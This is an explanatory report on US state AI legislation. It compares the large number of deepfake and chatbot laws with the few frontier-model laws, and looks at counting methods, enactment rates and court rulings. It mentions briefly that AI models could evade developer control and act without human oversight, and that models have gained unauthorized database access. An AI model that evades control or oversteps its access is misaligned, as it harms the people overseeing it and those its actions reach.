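# Why Democratic Legislatures Act on Visible AI Harms Before Catastrophic AI Risks

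## What does it mean to say that legislatures favor visible AI harms?

U.S. state legislatures have passed far more law on artificial intelligence than Congress has. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 144 state AI laws enacted in 2025 in its yearly review, *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Sixty-seven of them deal with deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Two, one from California and one from New York, deal with the risk that the most capable AI models could contribute to a disaster.

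The claim that legislatures favor visible AI harms combines a description, a theory of causes, a criticism and a forecast, and a person can accept one of these while rejecting the others. An obvious theory of causes, which may well be right, is that lawmakers act on what they and their voters can see. A student whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her is an identifiable victim with parents and a state representative, while nobody can name the victims of a future pandemic that an AI model helped to design, and there may never be any.

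### The terms

A *visible near-term harm* is a harm from AI that is already happening to identifiable people. Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example. Michigan became the 48th state with a deepfake law in August 2025, when its governor signed two bills that make it a crime to create AI sexual imagery of a real person without written consent (404 Media, *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*). Another example is harm from companion chatbots, which are AI systems that hold a continuing, personal, human-like conversation with a user. California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) requires companies to have a protocol for companion chatbot users who express suicidal thoughts. When Governor Gavin Newsom announced the law, he spoke of young people whom technology had already hurt (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting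 children*, 2025).

A *catastrophic risk* is the possibility of mass death, of damage on the scale of a billion dollars or more, or of humans losing control over AI. California's law on the subject, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), turns this into a legal test, which a law database reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

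- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Fifty casualties is a fairly low threshold for a catastrophe, since a bad industrial accident could reach it. The requirement that a catastrophe take one of the listed forms narrows the definition.

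SB 53 applies only to *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's test originally also required a training cost above $100 million, but the legislature later adopted California's test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and its definitions are nearly identical to those in the other two laws.

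*Salience* here means how readily an issue comes to mind and how much attention it gets, as distinct from how serious it is. Political scientists use the word in several ways, and in *A review of public issue salience*, Dennison (2019) judged the concept underspecified and at times contradictory. They do agree that salience is relative. Voters have limited attention, as the political scientists at Good Authority explain, so a hot summer or a flood can push crime down voters' list of concerns when nothing about crime has changed. An AI risk can likewise lose its place on a legislature's agenda without anyone having decided that it is less serious.

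*Salience bias* is a stronger term for giving a risk more or less priority than its probability and severity warrant because of how noticeable it is. Psychologists have proposed mechanisms that could produce it, including the availability heuristic (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind) and probability neglect (reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard for its likelihood). The availability heuristic could lead people to give catastrophic risks too little priority, while probability neglect could lead them to give those risks too much.

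### How a state bill becomes law

Each of the fifty states has its own legislature and governor, and most follow roughly the same steps to pass a bill. In California, a member of either house introduces it. Each member may introduce up to 35 bills per two-year session, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. A committee that specializes in the subject takes testimony, amends the text and votes. An appropriations committee then estimates the cost, and if it reaches a fairly low threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly, the lower house), the bill generally goes onto the "suspense file". The California Budget Center explains that the committee goes through hundreds of these bills quickly twice a year and announces which may proceed. The rest cannot advance that year, and the chairs typically do not say why.

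Surviving bills go to a vote of the full house, usually by simple majority. The second house then repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the first house has to agree to the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but this almost never happens. Other states' rules differ. In Arkansas, for example, a simple majority is enough to override, according to the Arkansas Senate's *How a Bill Becomes a Law*. Texas, North Dakota, Nevada and Montana hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues cite in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* as a reason to expect less legislation in 2026. The number of laws may therefore fall from an odd year to an even one without any change in priorities.

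Bills also change a great deal after they are introduced. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill became law on September 29, 2025, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. New York's legislature passed its frontier bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it in December and negotiated an amendment, which she signed in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the legislature's text with language close to California's.

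Neither the number of enacted laws nor the *enactment rate*, the share of introduced bills that become law, measures any of this. Committee chairs can also end a bill on the suspense file without giving a reason, so the official record is often not enough to tell whether a bill failed because of its cost, its opponents or a lack of interest.

### Four claims

The thesis that legislatures favor visible harms divides into four claims:

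1. **The pattern.** Legislatures pass more measures, and stronger ones, on visible near-term harms than on catastrophic risks.
2. **The cause.** Differences in salience produce that pattern.
3. **The error.** The resulting order of priorities is a mistake.
4. **The displacement.** Laws on visible harms make action on larger risks less likely, by using up attention, time or political will.

Testing whether legislatures favor visible harms requires reading the laws as well as counting them, because more laws are not always stronger laws. Some of the gap between sixty-seven laws and two would probably exist even if legislators worried about both kinds of harm equally, because the two kinds of law spread differently. A Michigan deepfake law does little for a victim in Ohio, so every state has a reason to pass its own. A single frontier law can reach most of the companies that matter if the right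 state passes it, and California has 32 of the top 50 AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

Even if legislatures do favor visible AI harms, salience may have little to do with it. DU-CAID, a site that publishes reports on AI legislation, attributes the success of sexual-deepfake bills to their legal form. Such a bill has a victim, a forbidden act and a punishment, and it fits into an existing criminal code. If that is the reason, the bills would pass even if their subject drew little attention. The site doesn't test this explanation, but anyone who credits salience has to rule it out. One way is to compare bills that are equally easy to draft but differ in how vivid their subjects are. Another is to compare what the same legislature did before and after a shocking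 event.

Events in California in 2024 give a second reason for caution. Both houses passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. The Assembly vote was 49 to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it selected models by their size and cost and ignored where people would use them, and that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed with the bill's author that the state could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe". So California ended 2024 without a frontier law even though its legislators had paid attention to catastrophic risk and voted to act on it. A veto message is weak evidence of a governor's motives. Newsom also pointed to more than a dozen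 bills that he had just signed on "specific, known risks", and a preference for known risks may itself be an effect of salience.

Even if salience drives lawmaking, it doesn't follow that legislatures are wrong to address visible harms first. Suppose a legislator never thought about AI until a constituent's daughter appeared in a deepfake, and then wrote a bill. Writing it may still have been the best use of her time if the harm was certain, the remedy was inexpensive and nobody yet knew what a good rule on catastrophic risk would contain. According to an analysis of SB 53 for a California State Assembly committee, some critics think the evidence is too limited to justify regulation and fear that early safeguards would stifle innovation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the problem an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53. Governments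 that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Someone who fears bad rules more than delay can endorse putting visible harms first, even if legislators did so by accident. Calling this order a bias assumes that this person is wrong, and showing that would take estimates of how likely and how severe the risks are and of what a law passed now could do about them, which a count of bills doesn't provide.

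The last of the four claims is that laws on visible harms displace laws on catastrophic risk. In autumn 2025 the California Governor's office published a list of newly signed bills that included SB 243 on companion chatbots, SB 53 on frontier AI, and Assembly Bill 621, which lets victims of deepfake pornography seek up to $250,000 from third parties who knowingly help to distribute it. Even if California should have put catastrophic risk first, its laws on chatbots and deepfakes did not keep SB 53 from passing in the same session. That is one state in one year, and displacement could be less obvious. For example, SB 53 might have kept its audits if legislators had had fewer other AI bills to argue over. Displacement is the hardest of the four claims to test because it depends on what the legislature would have done otherwise. A rival hypothesis is *capacity building*, in which passing one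 measure leaves behind staff, powers, definitions or coalitions that make the next one easier to pass.

Bills on visible harms do not always succeed either. CalMatters (2025) reported that Newsom signed SB 243 but rejected Assembly Bill 1064, a chatbot bill that child advocates thought would protect children better. The pattern, if it holds, is a tendency across many bills, so a single failure on either side does not refute it.

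### Cases that fit neither side neatly

Anyone who counts bills has to assign each one to a harm category, and cyberattacks that use AI are the hardest to place. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Such attacks could also be catastrophic, and the legislature named AI-enabled hacking as a catastrophic danger in the findings that open SB 53. Yet the law's definition covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack that does $2 billion of damage would fall outside that part of the definition if a criminal gang directed the model step by step, but inside it if the model acted on its own. Newsom's veto message, meanwhile, listed threats to critical infrastructure alongside deepfakes as "current" risks. Two careful researchers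 could therefore sort the same cybersecurity bill differently, and a result that depends on that choice is weak evidence.

Visible harms, such as those from chatbots, can grow very large without legally qualifying as catastrophic. SB 53 counts casualties from a single incident, so deaths that occur one user at a time would never reach its threshold, however many there were in total.

Some laws are general enough to cover both kinds of harm. California's Assembly Bill 316, also on the 2025 list, stops people who develop, alter or use AI from escaping liability by arguing that the technology acted autonomously. This would apply equally to a family's lawsuit over a chatbot and to one brought by survivors of a disaster, so counting the law under only one kind of harm would understate legislation on the other.

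Job loss is a difficult case for a different reason. Many people fear it, but the harm is diffuse, and a laid-off worker can seldom prove that AI, rather than a weak market or a bad manager, caused her layoff. Newsom listed workforce disruption among current risks in 2024 and signed protections for workers two years later (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Job loss also falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophe because it builds up over years and across employers rather than resulting from a single incident. It is therefore a useful comparison for testing whether visibility, rather than worry alone, leads legislatures to act. If states legislate on jobs as readily as on deepfakes, widespread worry may be enough to prompt action. If they do not, the difference may be that legislators can name a victim of a deepfake more easily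 than a victim of AI-related job loss.

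## How many state AI bills and laws address each kind of harm?

The three broadest counts of state AI laws passed in 2025 are 144, 150 and 159. The lowest, MultiState's, includes 67 laws on deepfakes and two on catastrophic risk. By number, then, legislatures pass far more measures on visible harms than on catastrophic risk.

A low total of laws on catastrophic risk could mean that legislators rarely write bills on the subject, or that committees and governors stop the bills legislators do write. Industry lobbying should mostly cause bills to fail, while a lack of interest should mostly keep them from being introduced.

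### Totals by year

MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) defines "AI-related" broadly, including task forces, budget items, autonomous vehicles and facial recognition as well as rules for AI companies. Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 345 technology laws in eight categories, one of which was AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), counts a law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". The *Policy and Governance* chapter of the preceding edition gives HAI's totals for the two previous years.

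The lowest figure for 2025 comes from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies privacy and technology policy. Its report, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a much lower count for 2023 than Stanford's, as background to a survey. The 2026 tally comes from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) and stops on July 1.

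| Year | Source | Bills introduced | Laws | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Hatz and colleagues | 191 | 14 | AI-related state bills |
| 2023 | Stanford HAI | – | 49 | AI-related state laws |
| 2024 | MultiState | 634 | 99 | Broad, including task forces, budgets and vehicles |
| 2024 | Stanford HAI | – | 131 | AI-related state laws |
| 2025 | MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | Same as for 2024 |
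| 2025 | Stanford HAI | – | 150 | Final text contains "artificial intelligence" |
| 2025 | Brennen and colleagues | – | 159 | AI laws, with data-center laws counted apart |
| 2025 | Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20 | Bills affecting private companies; nine of the 20 still unsigned |
| 2026, to July 1 | Brennen | – | 109 | AI laws, with data-center laws counted apart |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of state AI laws rose by 45% in MultiState's count but by 15% in Stanford's. The number of bills introduced nearly doubled in MultiState's count, so the share that became law fell from about 16% to 12%.

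States passed 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, down from 121 in the first half of 2025. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. These declines don't show a loss of interest, because Texas and three other states had no regular session in 2026 and California had not yet passed an AI law that year. In 2025, about a quarter of AI laws came after July 1.

The record is less complete for individual kinds of harm. The website Ballotpedia tracks only deepfake bills, and its *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) compares the laws passed by July 10 in each of two successive years. The numbers for chatbots and frontier models are small enough to list.

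| Harm category | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 52 by July 10 (Ballotpedia) | 64 by July 10 (Ballotpedia); 67 in the full year (MultiState) | – |
| Companion chatbots | 0 (Gluck and colleagues) | 2 (Brennen) | 14 by July 1 (Brennen) |
| Frontier models | 0 (MultiState) | 2 (MultiState) | 1, in Illinois, signed in July |

Of the 64 deepfake laws that Ballotpedia found in the first half of 2025, 42 addressed sexually explicit deepfakes and 8 addressed political ones. The gap is partly because many states had already passed laws on election deepfakes before the 2024 vote.

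Counting states is a useful check on counting laws, because a state that passes five small deepfake laws then counts no more than one that passes a single large one. By July 2025, 45 states had a law on sexually explicit deepfakes and 28 had one on political deepfakes. A year later, three had a frontier AI law. Connecticut has adopted only one part of the frontier laws, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

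### Why the totals for 2025 differ

The counts of 20 and 159 laws differ mostly because the groups were looking for different things. Gluck and colleagues wanted to identify new obligations for companies, so they left out updates to criminal statutes and bills on elections. Deepfake bills usually fall into those two groups, so the largest category in the broad counts is nearly absent from theirs. The same two frontier laws make up a tenth of their 20 laws and about 1.4% of MultiState's 144. Both figures are accurate, but the first could be used to argue that states take catastrophic risk seriously and the second to argue that they don't.

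The count of 20 enacted laws also needs some correction. Gluck and colleagues counted a bill as enacted once it had passed both houses, and nine of the 20 were still awaiting a governor's decision when they published in October 2025. Newsom then vetoed at least one of them, the chatbot bill AB 1064. The 20 also excludes laws that deal only with government use of AI, but the 210 includes such bills. By their breakdown, about 160 of the 210 bills put obligations on industry. Twenty out of 160 is 12.5%, somewhat higher than the roughly 9% they report.

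Anyone can repeat Stanford's keyword rule, but it misses a deepfake law that refers only to "computer-generated" images and counts a budget that mentions artificial intelligence once. Stanford's researchers found no AI laws in Rhode Island between 2016 and 2025. *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, mentions a Rhode Island law on AI and genomics (Hayden, 2026).

The difference between NYU's 159 and MultiState's 144 is harder to explain, because MultiState's definition is so broad that its total should be higher. Finding the reason would probably require comparing the two lists law by law.

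Coders also have to decide whether a law can belong to more than one category. Hayden's 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 have at least 387 category labels in total, so adding up his categories would count some laws more than once. MultiState sorts its 144 laws for 2025 into separate groups: 67 on deepfakes, 22 on the public sector's use of AI, 28 with mandates on private companies and 27 with no mandates. This puts some laws in odd places. In the November version of the list, two laws on sexual deepfakes, including California's AB 621, are grouped with the private-sector mandates and apparently not with the deepfake laws.

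That may partly explain why MultiState's count of deepfake laws fell from 68 in the autumn to 65 on November 21, then rose to 67 by the end of the year. The number of laws passed can't fall over time, so someone must have reclassified a few. The revision is small, but it is larger than the total number of frontier laws.

The disagreement over deepfakes is much wider between different sources. Hayden counts 82 deepfake laws over three years. Ballotpedia counts 174 since 2019, with 82% of them from 2024 and the first half of 2025, or about 143 in eighteen months. Even Hayden's figure is about forty times the number of frontier laws passed in the same period, so deepfake laws far outnumber frontier laws whichever source is right.

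Several smaller counting choices affect the enactment rate more than the total. In New York and some other states, members of each house introduce their own copy of a bill, although only one law can result. MultiState counts New York's two copies as two introductions but one law, so the state's enactment rate would appear to be only 50% even if every pair passed. Ballotpedia includes bills carried over from 2024 in its 2025 total. It also tracks resolutions, which are usually nonbinding statements of opinion. MultiState's 2025 list includes two Virginia laws that the governor signed in 2024, because the legislative session ran across both years.

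Counts attributed to the same source can also differ. Many researchers start from a list kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Its category for private-sector use covers 10.5% of the 1,033 bills it listed for 2025, or about 108. Gluck and colleagues found 295 bills on the list that put obligations on industry. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that NCSL tracked 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025. None of the NCSL categories that Gluck and colleagues reproduce is for catastrophic risk or frontier models, so a researcher could not use those labels alone to find SB 53 or count similar bills.

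### A count that someone else could repeat

A better count is possible, and it would not take unusual resources. It would need four steps:

1. Choose the universe and freeze it. It might be every bill from the 2025 sessions of the fifty legislatures whose text regulates how people make or use AI. Leave out resolutions. Treat companion bills as one bill, both when members introduce them and when they pass. Assign each law to the year in which it became law, and close the list only after the last governor has acted.
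2. Write the category rules before reading the bills. A bill could count as addressing catastrophic risk if its duties or penalties are aimed at mass death, damage on the scale of a billion dollars, or loss of control. It could count as addressing a visible near-term harm if they are aimed at an injury that identifiable people have already suffered. Everything else goes under "other". Each bill gets one main category, for the totals, and as many secondary ones as it needs.
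3. Have two people code every bill separately, then publish how often they agreed and how they settled the rest.
4. For each category, report how many bills members introduced, how many became law and how many of those laws create a binding duty. Say whom the duty binds.

For cybersecurity bills, which fit either category, the simplest remedy is to calculate the results twice, once with them in each.

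At the third step, the plain percentage of agreement would be misleading, because catastrophic-risk bills are so rare. Suppose that two people read 1,000 bills and each marks 20 as catastrophic, but that only 10 are the same bills. They agree on those 10 and on the 970 that neither marked, so their agreement is 98%, even though each rejected half of the other's choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

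κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each coder marks 2% of bills at random as addressing catastrophic risk, the coders would agree by chance on 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.1%, of bills. If they actually agree on 98%, kappa is (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most readers would want a higher kappa before trusting a count of catastrophic-risk bills.

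Only 28 of the 144 laws in MultiState's year-end count put specific mandates on private companies that develop or use AI. The two frontier laws are among them, but most deepfake laws are not, because they target the person who makes or shares the image. Frontier laws therefore make up about one in seventy of all AI laws, but one in fourteen of those with mandates for private companies.

### Does the gap arise at introduction or at passage?

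The number of laws in a category is a product of two things:

laws = bills introduced × enactment rate

MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) counts 1,080 AI bills, 301 of them about deepfakes. Sixty-eight of the deepfake bills had become law, an enactment rate of 22.6%. These figures date from between August and October of that year.

Roughly 8.5% of AI bills that were not about deepfakes passed. MultiState counted 1,208 AI bills and 144 laws at the end of the year, and subtracting 301 deepfake bills and 67 deepfake laws leaves 907 bills and 77 laws. The rate is approximate because the deepfake figures date from the autumn count. MultiState later added 128 bills to its total, some of which were presumably about deepfakes.

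The mixing makes little difference. If all 128 late bills had been about deepfakes, which is very unlikely, the enactment rates would be 15.6% for deepfakes and 9.9% for the rest. Using the autumn figures alone widens the gap. MultiState reported then that less than 11% of the 1,080 bills had become law, so at most 50 of the 779 bills on other subjects, or 6.4%, had passed. In Ballotpedia's separate list, 64 of about 335 deepfake bills, or 19%, had become law by July 10. A deepfake bill was therefore probably two or three times as likely to pass as the average AI bill on another subject.

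The vividness of deepfakes may not explain this. On the same MultiState page, 13 of 64 bills on state agencies' own use of AI became law, or 20%, even though inventories of government software do not bring a victim to mind. For bills on AI in health care, the figure was 9 of 83, or 11%. Deepfakes differ from government use mainly in that legislators wrote nearly five times as many bills about them.

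The number of frontier-model bills introduced has to be estimated, because Gluck and colleagues publish only percentages: 2.9% for "frontier/foundation" and 5.4% for "AI safety", a wider category that includes safety testing and whistleblower protection. The percentages in their chart fit a total of 239 labels on 210 bills, but not a total of 210. That would mean 7 frontier bills and 13 on AI safety. Seven is plausible, because they name frontier bills in California, New York, Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois. Together, the two categories cover at most 20 bills, and fewer if some bills carry both labels, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act seem to.

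| Subject of bills in 2025 | Introduced | Enactment rate | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 301 | 23% | 68 |
| Government use of AI | 64 | 20% | 13 |
| AI in health care | 83 | 11% | 9 |
| Frontier models | about 7 | about 29% | 2 |
| Frontier models and AI safety together | at most 20 | at least 10% | 2 |

On the narrow definition, legislators introduced 43 times as many deepfake bills as frontier bills, and 34 times as many became law. Frontier bills were slightly more likely to become law, so the entire gap in laws comes from the number of bills introduced. On the wide definition, legislators introduced 15 times as many deepfake bills, and these were a little over twice as likely to pass, so most of the gap still comes from the number introduced.

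Seven frontier bills, two of which became law, are too few to give a reliable rate of enactment. If the bills were independent trials with the same chance of becoming law, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 4% to 71%. They were not independent, since the RAISE Act and SB 53 both grew out of the debate over SB 1047. If New York's governor had vetoed the RAISE Act, the rate would have dropped from 29% to 14%. The rate in 2024 was zero, because Newsom vetoed the one frontier bill that reached him. So nobody can tell from these numbers whether a frontier bill is more or less likely to become law than a deepfake bill.

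The shortage of frontier bills is better established. It comes from a count of the bills legislators introduced rather than a sample, and an error of five or ten bills would hardly change it. The shortage is harder to interpret, partly because a frontier law reaches across state lines, which gives legislators elsewhere less reason to copy it. Introducing a bill also takes little effort. The New York and Texas legislatures each had 34 deepfake bills before them in 2025, most of which had no chance of becoming separate laws. Introductions measure what legislators want to be associated with at least as well as what they want to pass.

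Companion chatbots show how quickly the number of bills introduced can grow. The percentages in Gluck and colleagues' chart imply about 9 chatbot bills of all kinds in 2025. In the first half of 2026, legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion and similar chatbots, and 14 became law. The enactment rate was below 14%, lower than the rate for deepfakes, but legislators introduced so many bills that the number of states with such a law rose from two to more than a dozen in six months. Definitions differ here too. Brennen counts two companion-chatbot laws in 2025, Gluck and colleagues count five chatbot bills that passed both houses, and Hayden counts ten chatbot laws for 2023 to 2025.

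Employment was the sector with the most bills in Gluck and colleagues' list, about 23 by the same arithmetic. Only one of Gluck and colleagues' 20 bills, California's SB 7, was mainly about employment, and it is missing from MultiState's November list of new mandates on private companies. Most employment bills deal with hiring software and the monitoring of workers, so they are an imperfect test of how legislatures treat job loss. NCSL's category for AI's effect on labor and employment is a closer match. It contains 4.8% of NCSL's bills, or about 50, which is a sixth of MultiState's number for deepfakes. Legislators write far fewer bills about AI and work than about deepfakes, and the ones that would bind employers have mostly failed. Employers' opposition could explain the failures as easily as the lack of an identifiable victim.

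### What governance documents cover

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have measured attention in another way, and their results look quite different. They used AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. The pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 950 documents, and CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an expansion to more than 1,000. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores each document on 24 kinds of risk. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, and 3 means it describes specific measures against the risk, typically in a paragraph or more.

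The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists security weaknesses in AI systems, failures of governance, and lack of capability or robustness as the risks that the most documents cover. Deepfakes do not appear on that list. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used the same scores for 684 federal documents and give exact numbers, some of which are closest to the harms that matter here:

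| Kind of risk | Federal documents that mention it | Share of those with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 22% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 27% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 39% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 38% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 43% |
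| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 26% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 45% |

Judging by these numbers, the federal government gives mass harm nearly as much attention as disinformation, and is slightly more likely to propose something specific about mass harm. About one in six federal documents mentions cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, while about one in seventy state AI laws is a frontier law.

The comparison is unfair in several ways. The federal government is responsible for defense, and 415 of the 684 documents discuss national security. Many of the documents are bills that Congress never passed, and mentioning a danger in a bill is much easier than passing the bill. A document also counts toward every risk it mentions. The 684 documents contain 2,628 mentions, or nearly four each, whereas a typical state deepfake law has one subject. A defense bill with one sentence about AI-designed weapons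 therefore counts as much toward mass harm as a bill devoted entirely to that danger.

The category names can also mislead. "Security" here means the risk that someone attacks or exploits an AI system, and "robustness" means the risk that the system fails to work. An instruction to a federal agency to protect its software would qualify, and neither category is equivalent to catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Sexual deepfakes have no category of their own and might be counted under toxic content or targeted manipulation.

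The scores are approximate, and the researchers were still validating them when they published the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses a copy of the archive from March 23, 2026. According to CSET, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. They found that the models tended to mark a document as covering a risk when it merely used governance language. This error would inflate the count of brief mentions more than the count of detailed measures, so the documents with specific measures are safer to count. There are 48 such documents for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm and 10 for AI pursuing its own goals, and both figures include proposals that never became law.

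## What do visible-harm laws and catastrophic-risk laws require?

Most deepfake laws punish people for things they have already done. Catastrophic-risk laws apply to a few large companies before anything has gone wrong, but they mostly let each company write its own safety plan and then require it to follow the plan. The law on companion chatbots has changed fastest. In 2025 California's SB 243 required little more than warnings and a suicide protocol. A year later California and New York were restricting what a chatbot can tell a child.

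| Law | Who must comply | When the duty applies | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan sexual-deepfake law (2025) | Anyone who makes or shares the image | Once the image exists | 1 year in jail and $3,000; 3 years and $5,000 in aggravated cases | Prosecutors; the victim can also sue |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal, 2025) | Anyone who publishes the image; platforms that host it | After publication | 2 years in prison, or 3 if the victim is a minor; civil penalties for platforms | Federal prosecutors; Federal Trade Commission |
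| California AB 2355, political ads (2024) | Political committees | When the ad runs | $5,000 per violation | Fair Political Practices Commission |
| California SB 243, chatbots (2025) | Chatbot operators | While the product is in use | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | Injured users |
| California SB 1119, chatbots and children (2026) | Chatbot operators | Before release and during use | $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
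| New York S. 9051-B, chatbots and children (2026) | Chatbot operators | While the product is in use | $25,000 per violation, plus damages | Attorney general |
| California SB 53, frontier models (2025) | Frontier developers | Before release, and after an incident | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, frontier models (amended 2026) | Frontier developers | Before release, and after an incident | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
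| Illinois SB 315, frontier models (2026) | Frontier developers | Before release, and after an incident | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |

### Sexual deepfakes

Michigan's law against sexual deepfakes is fairly typical of state laws. The crime becomes a felony if, for example, the offender acts for profit or to extort the victim. Laws of this kind generally don't require companies that develop general-purpose image models to stop them from producing sexual deepfakes, although California's AB 621 does cover third parties who help distribute the images.

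The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act creates a criminal offense and a removal duty for platforms. To convict someone of publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person depicted did not consent and had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in public or commercially. They must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher intended or caused harm. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Because the platform's duty starts with a request, it limits an image's spread but does little to prevent the first post.

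### Political deepfakes in court

California's AB 2355 is a disclosure law that requires political committees to label any advertisement they run that was made or substantially altered with AI. It does not apply to a private citizen who posts a fake video of a candidate.

In 2024 California also passed two broader laws, and the court in *Kohls v. Bonta* struck down both. The lead plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had posted a parody campaign advertisement that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to ridicule her candidacy. One of the laws, AB 2839, prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing materially deceptive content about candidates, generally from 120 days before an election. It required satire to carry a label.

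Judge John Mendez, of the federal district court in Sacramento, blocked almost all of AB 2839 in October 2024. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, the state had to show that the law was the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Mendez accepted that honest elections are such an interest, but he thought rebuttals and existing remedies such as defamation suits would restrict less speech. The required label was also a problem because its letters had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, so it would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. The judge left in force only a rule on spoken disclosures in audio recordings.

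In August 2025 Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. That month he also ruled against AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. He found that it conflicted with Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

Kohls did worse in Minnesota, where violating the election-deepfake law is a crime. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. She found that Kohls had no standing because he labeled his videos as parody, and that his co-plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue. She did not decide whether the law was constitutional, so her refusal is little evidence of whether such laws can survive.

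Laws against sexual deepfakes are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than laws against election deepfakes. The supreme courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota had already upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, largely because those laws protect victims' privacy. Election deepfake laws restrict political speech, which American courts protect most strongly. Counts of enacted deepfake laws still include those that courts have struck down, so they somewhat overstate how many election deepfake laws can be enforced.

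### Companion chatbots

SB 243 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) has three main requirements. An operator must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It can't offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users in danger to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexual images. The knowledge condition limits these duties to minors considerably, because an operator that never asks users their age will often not know it.

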